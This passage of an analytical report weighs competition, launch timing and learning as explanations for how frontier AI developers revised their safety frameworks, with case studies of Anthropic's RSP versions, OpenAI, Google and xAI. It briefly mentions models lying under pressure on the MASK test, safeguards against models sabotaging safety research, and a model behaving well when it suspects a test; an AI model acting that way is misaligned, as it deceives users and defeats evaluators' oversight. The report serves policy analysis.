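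Some press coverage made the new rule sound stricter than it is. The Indian Express article *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Under the appendix, Anthropic's duty to delay lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if no rival has released a comparable model.

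In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a Wall Street Journal report that attributed the policy change to competitive pressures left out a lot but "doesn't seem wrong". He thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wasn't going to keep its promises, but insisted that it had broken them.

### Similar conditions at other companies

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Anthropic had put a similar footnote in its own policy six months before OpenAI's clause.

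Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure, not safety, drives the company's decisions. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said the race to the bottom was speeding up. Neither offered evidence about why OpenAI wrote the clause.

The same revision contained changes that competition explains less well. OpenAI stopped testing its models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether the company was just trying to increase revenue. An AI safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI found the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model is in use. Competition could therefore explain the adjustment clause but have little to do with the rest of the document.

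The Future of Life Institute's review panel found that four companies had weakened their pause commitments, but the evidence is uneven. Readers can check the finding for Anthropic and OpenAI against the wording above. The panel judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had weakened its own commitments, but the institute's staff quote no text from either framework in their summary of the findings.

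In Meta's case, the claim is hard to reconcile with METR's comparison of frameworks, which recorded a promise, in force in December 2025, to stop development if Meta couldn't mitigate a critical risk. The panel had both the older framework and a second document Meta published, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, in a version dated 7 April 2026. Either Meta retreated from that promise in the newer document, or the panel read the promise less generously than METR did.

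For Google DeepMind, the panel graded version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. SaferAI's researchers had already documented vaguer wording in version 3.0, but it concerned the threshold for AI research and the arrangements for internal review, not any promise to pause. GovAI's more relevant finding is that both companies consider how much risk their models add to what competitors already pose. This supports the panel's view that the companies measure themselves against rivals, but it doesn't establish that either one withdrew a commitment. The claim that these two companies retreated rests mainly on the panel's judgement.

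The institute's headline finding is also broader than the remark it is based on. In the key findings, "reviewers" argue that the retreat by all four companies has "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but in the detailed section only one reviewer says this, and only about Anthropic. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* repeated the broader claim as the panel's view, though it also cautioned that several of the reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI.

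The panel's reviewers observed that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices", and the institute concluded that this encourages a collective race to the bottom. Anthropic, however, wrote in the appendix that commitments of this kind may help avoid an "inadvertent" race to the bottom.

Either view could be right, depending on how much companies can see of each other. Two developers might each promise to hold back as long as the other does. Both will hold back if each can verify that the other is doing so. If neither can, each has to allow for the possibility that the other has gone ahead, so both go ahead. An unconditional promise avoids this, but a company that keeps one while its rival continues bears the full competitive disadvantage.

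Companies currently seem to know little about each other's safety standards. OpenAI said it paused some of its work in 2026 without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the company's proposals. This makes the panel's pessimism plausible.

Companies attach the same condition to pausing the whole field. The Future of Life Institute notes that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed, within days of each other, the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on several well-resourced companies in several countries stopping together on verifiable terms, and none offered to go first.

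### Reading a motive from a clause

Outsiders can learn from a competitor-contingent clause what a company may do if its rivals cut corners, but not why the company wrote it. One company might write the clause to protect its market share, and another might write the same clause because it believes the world gets more dangerous if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on.

Anthropic presents itself as the second kind of company. It argued in version 3.0 that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Rivalry is the cause either way. But Gallagher's argument about investors holds only if Anthropic is the first kind, and Anthropic's text alone can't show that.

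In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay when it is ahead, and to acknowledge in its risk reports when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the overall risk. A company interested only in sales would have little reason to make either promise. But the promise to delay ends when Anthropic loses its lead. A company interested only in public safety would still ask whether going ahead makes the world safer, which losing a lead doesn't settle. Anthropic seems to have both motives.

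In Version 3.0, Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and the others press on, "has not yet arisen". It changed the rule because it thought this situation was likely enough to prepare for. That counts against the view that rivals had already forced the change, but it doesn't refute the competition explanation, since companies can respond to competition they expect. In February 2026, the competitive disadvantage of pausing was still a forecast, so Kaplan's "if" fits better than Gallagher's "while".

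Anthropic's defenders can also point out, as Karnofsky does, that the policy always allowed for revision, but the permitted grounds for loosening it widened with each major version. They went from an extreme emergency in 2023 to a rival with weaker safeguards in 2024, and in 2026 Anthropic made its main promise to delay conditional on having a significant lead. A reader of the 2023 version would not have expected the grounds to become this broad.

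Those who blame competition also reply that Anthropic kept its pause commitment as long as doing so required no sacrifice, and dropped it when an expensive pause became a real possibility. If the company had always thought unilateral pauses were pointless, they argue, it could have said so in 2023.

The public record doesn't settle whether that reply is right, but the reply has weak points. Anthropic did not invoke its 2024 escape clause, since version 3.0 names no rival that had passed a threshold without protections. It rewrote the policy instead, which may help the critics, because the company didn't wait for its own condition to come true. The timing helps them less because it fits both explanations. A company learns what a rule would make it give up, and whether anyone can apply it, at about the same time, as its models get close to the threshold.

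Anthropic also kept some promises that were burdensome. Mowshowitz credits the old policy with getting the ASL-3 safeguards built. Inconvenience alone was evidently not enough to make Anthropic drop a commitment, although safeguards burden a company far less than an open-ended halt. Whether a promise survives competition may depend on how much it burdens the company.

### Companies that paused anyway

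If investors and compute providers won't tolerate restraint, a company that delays a model should suffer for it. Gallagher gives no example of a backer objecting to a safety commitment, so the events of late 2026 are a useful test.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026). Eleven days later it announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. Amodei had said that the delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, and that more than 100 additional employees were moving from building models to safety and security work.

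This is weak evidence against the claim that investors will punish any pause. One opening price is a noisy measure, and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. The delay was also short, and smaller-scale research continued. Amodei himself wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nobody yet knows how shareholders would react to a year-long halt while OpenAI and Google kept releasing models.

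OpenAI's conduct is harder to explain by competition. It paused some training in August 2026 while rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Although competition had not eased, it later suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said put it at a competitive disadvantage. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, links the later suspension to a series of security incidents, which suggests that alarming events can outweigh competition for a while.

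Both companies chose these pauses, however, and could end them when they liked, whereas Hermle and Leicht were writing about promises that bind a company in advance. An Anthropic board member, quoted by Semafor, contrasted the new policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up because he knew the Sirens would tempt him. A company that expects competitive pressure has the most reason to bind itself in advance and, once the pressure arrives, the most reason to drop the commitment. Companies could pause voluntarily and still abandon binding promises because of competition.

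Competition can also push standards up. Amodei concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" but argues that a "Race to the Top" counteracts it. He describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. These are claims about his own company, but the mechanism is plausible, so rivalry alone doesn't predict whether a policy will become stricter or looser.

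In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude. Hours later, its rival OpenAI took the government work, announcing a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. But consumers seem to have rewarded Anthropic's refusal, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts over the following days.

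By the end of the year both companies were asking for rules that would bind everyone. Amodei wrote that only law could ensure wide compliance, and OpenAI argued that common standards would remove the disadvantage of being careful. Companies would say this if restraint put them at a disadvantage, though large companies can also benefit from rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet. But Tegmark told Axios that AI companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years and that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place".

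## The case that release timing dominates

Some observers think a company changes a safety rule when the rule is about to block a launch or embarrass the company at one. That would explain why a company edits a particular sentence in a particular week, whereas competition can explain only why it wants looser rules in general. Gallagher comes close to this view in her summary of the Midas Project's case files, where she writes that when a commitment conflicts with shipping a model, "the commitments seem to give way".

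This explanation is easier to test than the competition argument, because outsiders can often check the dates and the wording. But usually only the company knows whether it could have complied with the old wording in time.

Karnofsky, who worked on Anthropic's policy, wrote in a passage Gallagher quotes that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". That pressure is presumably greatest when a finished model is awaiting assessment. Karnofsky didn't believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, and he was describing pressure on test results rather than on the policy's text. But a company can get a model past a rule by amending the rule as well as by judging the model leniently.

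### A footnote eight days before a launch

The best evidence for the timing explanation is version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which changed a footnote about theft by insiders. Anthropic never promised that ASL-3 security would stop every thief, but the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees who also work for a government. From 14 May 2025, it excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders".

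The second group may be large, because it includes any employee with access to systems that process model weights. The old wording required ASL-3 security to be robust against an engineer who runs training jobs and decides on her own to copy the weights and sell them. The new wording dropped that requirement if her job gave her access to those systems.

On 22 May, eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. Anthropic had not concluded that the model crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but it couldn't rule this out, so it called the step precautionary and provisional.

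Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, made the connection the next day. He welcomed the protections but objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute so you can meet requirements". Anthropic had already described the change as minor, but Greenblatt wasn't sure, because nobody outside the company knew how many employees had the relevant access. He thought the group could be a large share of the technical staff if it included everyone who could work with the weights outside a restricted interface.

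He also argued that a weaker standard for insiders reduces protection against outsiders, because criminal groups commonly break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. Employees would also find it harder to hold the company to its standard. A security-minded engineer can judge how easily she could steal the weights, but that shows little about compliance if the standard no longer covers her.

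Anthropic justified the change by arguing that stolen weights add little to the dangers ASL-3 addresses. An amateur who wants help with a biological weapon is unlikely to get it by stealing a model, and the risks from a model that can do an entry-level researcher's job don't depend on theft. Greenblatt replied that someone else might steal the model for its commercial value, and it could then spread widely. A less careful developer could also use a stolen model to speed up its own research. And ASL-3 security has to be adequate for every model up to the next threshold, including models much more capable than Opus 4.

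Greenblatt's suspicion about motive came from the order of events. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic decided that it couldn't rule out that its model had reached the threshold. If it decided this before 14 May, the stricter insider rule applied for at least a few days. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's security met the new rule but not the old one, since otherwise the company would have had little reason to change the rule. In that case, Anthropic might have been in breach of its own policy until the change.

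Greenblatt also offered innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old rule with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, or a late security review might have found a gap that the company covered with stopgaps. It might also have made its decision about the model after 14 May, though that would have been only about a week before release. He did not claim to know which of these was true, and he ended with questions, including what had triggered the change.

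He also didn't think a temporarily lower level of security for Opus 4 was a big deal, and he thought other companies had made worse security commitments.

A company could plausibly want to drop the requirement for strict protection against insiders permanently, whatever it planned to release that month, because such protection slows research every day. In Greenblatt's own illustration, a second, randomly chosen person might have to inspect all the code and commands each time someone worked with the weights, and the office might have to be cut off from the internet.

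Even so, the edit would probably have come at about the same time. No earlier model had triggered ASL-3, so the insider rule had never applied. Opus 4 was the first model that required Anthropic to comply with it, which gave the company its first pressing reason to ask what compliance would involve. The eight-day gap makes it likely that the launch prompted the edit, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic was avoiding a breach or correcting a rule it now thought was badly designed.

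### The promise to define ASL-4

On the day Opus 4 came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported that Anthropic had also abandoned an older promise. In 2023, the company had said it would "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that a dangerous model would not exist before the next, more dangerous level had been defined. Anthropic was now treating Opus 4 as ASL-3, but Lovely found no public definition of ASL-4 in the current policy.

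An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated. Since October 2024, the numbered levels had referred to sets of safeguards, and Anthropic no longer had to define each level in advance. After the article appeared, the company added that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely accepted this but noted that the original promise was more specific, because it also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model getting close to ASL-4. The current policy didn't include these tests.

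He also criticised how Anthropic had disclosed the change. Its main list of versions did not mention the dropped promise, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. When he asked what a commitment was worth if it could be withdrawn without public scrutiny, the spokesperson denied that Anthropic could update the policy "at any time" and pointed to the required board approval.

This case supports the timing explanation less well than the footnote does. Anthropic dropped the promise as part of a general rewrite, seven months before the launch at which it came due. It then did some of the promised work in version 2.1, which appeared in March 2025, 52 days before Opus 4, and clarified which capabilities would require safeguards beyond ASL-3. If the company had only wanted to make a launch easier, it would not have needed to add thresholds that later models might cross. The case does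 show that a company can drop a promise well before it becomes inconvenient, and a search for edits in the weeks before a launch would miss that.

### Three launches without a revision

The Midas Project's other cases are about whether a company followed or correctly interpreted its own rules when it released a model. None of them began with a revision, so they don't explain why companies rewrite their policies, but they can show what a company does when a rule conflicts with a launch.

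OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. In its safety report, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. Under the Preparedness Framework, a High rating in cybersecurity calls for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving its users or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of launching the model without these safeguards, which could also violate California's SB 53.

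OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only when strong cyber capabilities occur "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safety report clarified what it had meant. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability.

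The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped the global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Gallagher reports that two outside readers, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

This case comes closest of the three to a revision. OpenAI did not change the framework's text, but it published a narrower reading of a safeguard in the document announcing a new model. The broader reading would have applied to that model. This is strong evidence that the launch determined when the clarification appeared. It is weaker evidence about motive, because OpenAI may have always read the rule that way and had no reason to say so earlier, since no previous model had received the rating.

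The critics of OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted different things. Greenblatt objected that Anthropic had changed its rule just before a launch, while Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 lets companies change their plans as needed and only forbids them to violate or lie about them. A company that expects to break its own rule therefore has a legal reason to amend it first, and since January 2026 it has risked a fine if it doesn't. That would naturally lead to more revisions shortly before launches.

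The dispute with Google concerns a missing evaluation. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, the Gemini 3 mode for harder reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

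A Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations, those behind Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), applied. Asked again, the company said that additional evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro for seven days while Google cited the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

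The inference is reasonable but unproven. A company can raise scores substantially by letting the same model work longer on each problem, so the jump alone doesn't prove there was a new model. But Google's first answer was weak even if it was accurate, because the rule refers to an increase in performance, whatever causes it. The second answer is harder to judge because Google gave the Midas Project a conclusion without the results.

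Google revised its framework 64 days after the Deep Think launch, and it doesn't seem to have loosened this rule. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, found that the revised framework explained more clearly when and how the company reassesses new versions of its models. If the dispute influenced the revision, it may have made the policy clearer.

### A limit that xAI broke, kept and then removed

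xAI's case has the clearest numbers. The rule it broke with Grok Code Fast 1 comes from the framework that xAI (2025) published on 20 August, which required a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on the MASK test. MASK puts a model under pressure to say something false, asks it the same thing neutrally, and counts a lie when the model contradicts what it appears to believe. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

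xAI excused the model's 71.9% on the ground that it didn't expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. Elsewhere in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), however, the company wrote that the model could serve as a general-purpose chatbot, and gave this as the reason for running most of its usual safety tests.

AI Lab Watch, which spotted the breach, noted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the rule made no exception for a model's purpose or abilities. It also thought the rule was nearly worthless, because a model that says what its instructions push it to say isn't necessarily pursuing its own goals, and one that is pursuing them might behave well whenever it suspects a test. Stein-Perlman told The Information that xAI was violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly".

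xAI did not change the limit that August or soon afterwards, as it should have if launches drove revisions. xAI (2025) repeated the limit word for word in a new framework at the end of December. In the meantime it had released Grok 4.1, whose reasoning version had a dishonesty rate of 49%, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). That was one percentage point within the limit. Gallagher calls the figure an honesty rate, but xAI's table lists it as dishonesty. By April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a rate of 27% on a modified version of the test.

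xAI kept its numerical limit until 30 June 2026, when a new framework took effect (xAI, 2026). The company now promises to go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable on all the available evidence. Nine days after the framework took effect, xAI, by then part of SpaceX, launched Grok 4.5, according to *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026). The article appeared on a news site that calls its reporters "minds".

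This was a real revision, and its dates fit the timing explanation almost as well as those of Anthropic's footnote. But the scores fit it badly, because the previous model had passed easily and nothing suggests that Grok 4.5 would have failed. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67% for Grok 4.5, but on a regraded test that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying, so the figure doesn't show how the model would have done under the old limit. The new framework also uses terms from the European Union's code of practice, which suggests a legal reason for rewriting it that summer.

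The three cases suggest that launches put pressure on safety rules, as Gallagher argues. But they also show that a company in a hurry to launch doesn't need to revise its policy first. OpenAI reinterpreted its rule, Google said that old tests covered a new product, and xAI released the model anyway. So the wish to launch can't fully explain why companies sometimes revise their policies. The legal risk of leaving a broken rule in place might explain it, but only for revisions made since SB 53 took effect.

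### Counting the days

Going through one company's revisions in order and counting how many came shortly before a release is more informative than pointing to a few striking coincidences. Those can mislead, because people remember the revisions made just before a launch and forget the rest. The following calculation is this report's own.

Suppose that a company releases a major model every 70 days and revises its policy on dates unrelated to its releases. Each revision has a 14 in 70 chance, or 0.2, of falling in the 14 days before a launch. The probability that at least three of five revisions do so is the sum of the probabilities for exactly three, four and five:

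10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.06

For each of Anthropic's first five revisions, the time between the date it took effect and the next announcement of a new or upgraded Claude model was as follows.

| Revision | In effect from | Next Claude release | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 | 7 |
| v2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, 22 May 2025 | 52 |
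| v2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, 22 May 2025 | 8 |
| v3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (limited release), 7 April 2026 | 42 |
| v3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (limited release), 7 April 2026 | 5 |

Three of the five fall within 14 days, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time if releases came every 70 days. Between the first and last releases in the table, Anthropic actually announced models about every 59 days on average, and about 23% of the days in that period fell within 14 days of the next announcement. Using that figure raises the probability to about 9%. This is mildly suggestive, and many researchers wouldn't treat it as a finding.

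The result is also fragile. Some people wouldn't call the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a major release, because it kept its old name, or Claude 3.5 Haiku, because it was a smaller model. Anthropic announced both on the same day and released Haiku in early November. Without those two, the next release after version 2.0 was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 132 days later. Only two of the five revisions would then fall in the window, and under the 70-day assumption, at least two would do so by chance about 26% of the time. The 14-day window is also arbitrary. A 30-day window includes the same three revisions, but at least three would fall in it by chance about 37% of the time. The formula also treats the five revisions as independent, although there are two pairs in which both revisions precede the same release.

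The table stops at version 3.1 because Anthropic's releases came much faster after that. By August 2026, xAI was comparing Grok 4.6 with Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, all newer than the models in the table. At roughly one release a month, about half of all dates fall within 14 days of a launch, so a short gap between a policy revision and a launch is weak evidence that the two are linked.

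The content of the revisions weakens the pattern further. Version 3.1 came closest to a launch, but Anthropic described both of its main changes as clarifications that did not significantly alter the policy. One of them may have mattered more. Readers had noticed that the AI research threshold could mean doubling either the overall rate of AI progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic confirmed that it meant the rate of progress. That is probably harder to double, since research also depends on computing power and experiments that take time. The timing explanation would be stronger if Mythos Preview came close to doubling researchers' productivity.

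Version 3.0 was by far the most important loosening, and it came six weeks before the next release. Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6, the model most likely to have required removing the pause commitment. The company had decided that the model did not cross version 2.2's threshold for automating entry-level research.

On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out this threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. A company has a reason to revise a rule that might soon apply to its next model, even before any launch date is near. The timing explanation can account for this if it includes launches that are months away rather than days, but it is then much harder to distinguish from the claim that companies anticipate competition.

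Even if policy revisions clustered much more strongly around releases, the timing wouldn't establish the motive. Companies test their models most intensively just before release, which is also when they discover that a rule is unclear or requires something they can't measure. In October 2024, Anthropic reported several lapses from its first year under its policy. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and it had replaced some test tasks without first amending the policy, which an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring. It changed or clarified both rules in version 2.0, a week before releasing the upgraded Sonnet. Both a company learning from its tests and one removing obstacles to a launch would have made those edits then.

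For version 2.2, Anthropic's internal records could probably settle the question. They would show when someone first proposed changing the footnote, when the company decided it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and whether the company's security met the old standard on that day.

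## The case that evidence and learning dominate

When Anthropic wrote the first safety framework in 2023, AI models did little more than chat. The company had to guess which dangers would come first, how to detect them and how much protection would be enough. According to the learning explanation, the disputed revisions mainly fix guesses that turned out badly. METR found that the companies' policies all provide for updates.

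Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, also gives an account that supports this explanation. He has described in detail what he thinks was wrong with the old policy, though he is defending his own work.

### What Anthropic says it learned

Anthropic reviewed its original hopes for the policy when it published version 3.0 in February 2026. It counted ASL-3 as a success because it had built better classifiers to meet the standard and found that the safeguards were feasible at a reasonable cost. It was more disappointed with the capability thresholds.

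Anthropic had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a threshold, and to use that finding to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large trial involving real laboratory work, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that the company has more powerful models by the time the results are in.

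An if-then rule is hard to apply when nobody can tell whether its condition has been met. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 required ASL-3 safeguards, so it switched them on as a precaution. It could do this because it was able to put those safeguards in place. It didn't expect to have the next level's safeguards in time, so the same caution there would mean a pause, possibly for years, on evidence too weak to persuade anyone else to join in. To avoid the pause, Anthropic would have to claim more confidence than it had that the condition hadn't been met.

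So ambiguity alone doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. The company could have kept resolving doubts in favour of caution, but that would have been very burdensome because the next safeguards were so difficult.

Anthropic wrote that those safeguards might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action". It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting model weights from theft. RAND's top standard, SL5, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers even when they make the theft a top priority, and RAND calls it "currently not possible".

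However, according to Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund's analysis for GovAI, the security standard Anthropic moved from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry was SL4, one level below SL5. SL4 is still very demanding, since it is meant to prevent theft by states, but RAND's remark about SL5 doesn't show that SL4 was impossible.

Anthropic also says it recognised at the outset, rather than learning along the way, that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company. It had hoped that governments would be helping by then, but the help didn't come.

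Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because the thresholds were ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly meet some of the requirements alone. Of these reasons, only the ambiguity is clearly something it learned from testing its models.

### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky says the revision was mainly about learning from design flaws and fixing them. He denies that a recent loss of hope in regulation prompted it, because he thinks that hope had faded well before. He helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the company's policy. He gives his personal views rather than Anthropic's, and takes significant responsibility for the change.

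He judges the old policy against three goals he had in 2023. He says a voluntary pause by AI companies was not one of them.

One goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and Karnofsky reports partial success. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks in biology and chemistry without something like the RSP. Researchers built the necessary classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. Other staff then had to fit the classifiers into the company's products, handle complaints about blocked harmless requests, decide which customers to exempt, and make sure that partners selling access to the models applied the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public commitment backed by the company's leaders made it easier to get their help. Karnofsky is unsure whether this one goal was worth so much effort.

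Karnofsky is more doubtful about security. The policy led Anthropic to focus on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data can leave its network, which makes a very large file slow to steal. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected less exciting improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it had to stop even sophisticated technical employees who were authorised to use the weights. Karnofsky considers that unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks the company would probably have met even without the limits on outgoing data.

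This supports the innocent explanation for why Anthropic changed the footnote eight days before it released Opus 4. On that account, the company was correcting a rule that was too demanding and that its own staff understood differently. But it also makes Greenblatt's suspicion more plausible, because if the stricter standard was unrealistic in the available time, Anthropic may well have been unable to meet it at launch.

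Karnofsky thinks the policy had stopped working for the levels above ASL-3. People generally understood it to require protection against state-backed thieves once models became capable enough, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach that point within two years. He saw no way to be ready in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Staff could gamble on long shots, or they could improve security gradually and hope that the requirement didn't apply soon. Neither approach led to the focused effort that the ASL-3 requirements had produced.

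The pressure on test results that Karnofsky described came from these high stakes. A finding of dangerous capability could force Anthropic to stop, yet he expected that pausing alone would bring the public little benefit. When the evidence is unclear, knowing this can sway even people who are being honest.

He also wanted to try out practices that lawmakers could later require. Some laws now require companies to have a framework, but he sees none that comes close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. He concluded that lawmakers are much more willing to require what companies already do.

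He had also hoped that the policies would build agreement about the risks, and he reports some progress. To justify its claim that it met the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic wrote a report for its board and the public. When someone later proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they'd have to explain it in the next update.

METR's original proposal assumed that a company could recognise when its models posed an immediate catastrophic danger, and tell the public. Karnofsky now thinks this assumption was a mistake. Nine months after activating its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial.

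He concludes that a safety goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, as the target for jailbreaks was. The company set the old policy's targets by working out what would keep the risk low, without checking whether it could reach them.

The dates complicate this account, because Karnofsky began pushing for the new approach in February 2025, three months before Anthropic first activated ASL-3. He had been advising the company for some time and had already seen problems. But Anthropic's long struggle to establish how dangerous its models were came mostly afterwards, so it could at most have strengthened a view he already held. His early start also makes it less likely that a particular launch in 2026 caused the rewrite.

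His claim about pressure has held up better. He predicted that people would find it easier to be honest about risk once a bad finding had less drastic consequences. Under the new rules, Anthropic stated in a November securities filing that it had met its AI research threshold. This fits his prediction, but the models had also improved a great deal by then, Anthropic had reworded the threshold twice, and companies have legal reasons to be frank with investors.

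Anthropic could also have relieved the pressure by keeping the pause commitment and letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky wants outside review but calls it experimental and high-stakes, since a reviewer who has seen confidential evidence can damage the company unfairly and is hard to rebut in public. Independent reviewers are also scarce. Many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as people at AI safety nonprofits and may become large donors to them. These are good reasons to choose reviewers carefully, but they don't show that Anthropic had to drop the pause commitment.

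### Outside analysts who partly agree

Williams and Freund, who write for themselves rather than for GovAI, disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, including its ASL-3 protections, but weakened its promises about stronger ones it had yet to build. This is roughly what one would expect if the company had found it could meet some of its rules but not others. A company that wanted to save money immediately would have started by lowering existing safeguards.

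Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a promise to publish a risk report every three to six months. These reports cover all its public models and the internal ones it thinks pose significantly greater risks, and explain why the company decided to proceed. Williams and Freund say no other frontier developer does this in a structured way. They also welcome the Frontier Safety Roadmap, because under the old policy Anthropic had promised to meet standards for more advanced models without defining those standards or explaining in any detail how it would meet them.

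They compare three options for Anthropic. It could keep the pause commitment and honour it, at the risk of falling behind. It could keep the commitment but rely on the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little danger. Or it could openly drop the commitment and offer something else. They prefer the third option, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

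Their agreement supports the learning explanation less than it seems to. They describe the company's main justification as the collective action problem, which is an argument about competition, and they place the distorted incentives that Karnofsky describes second.

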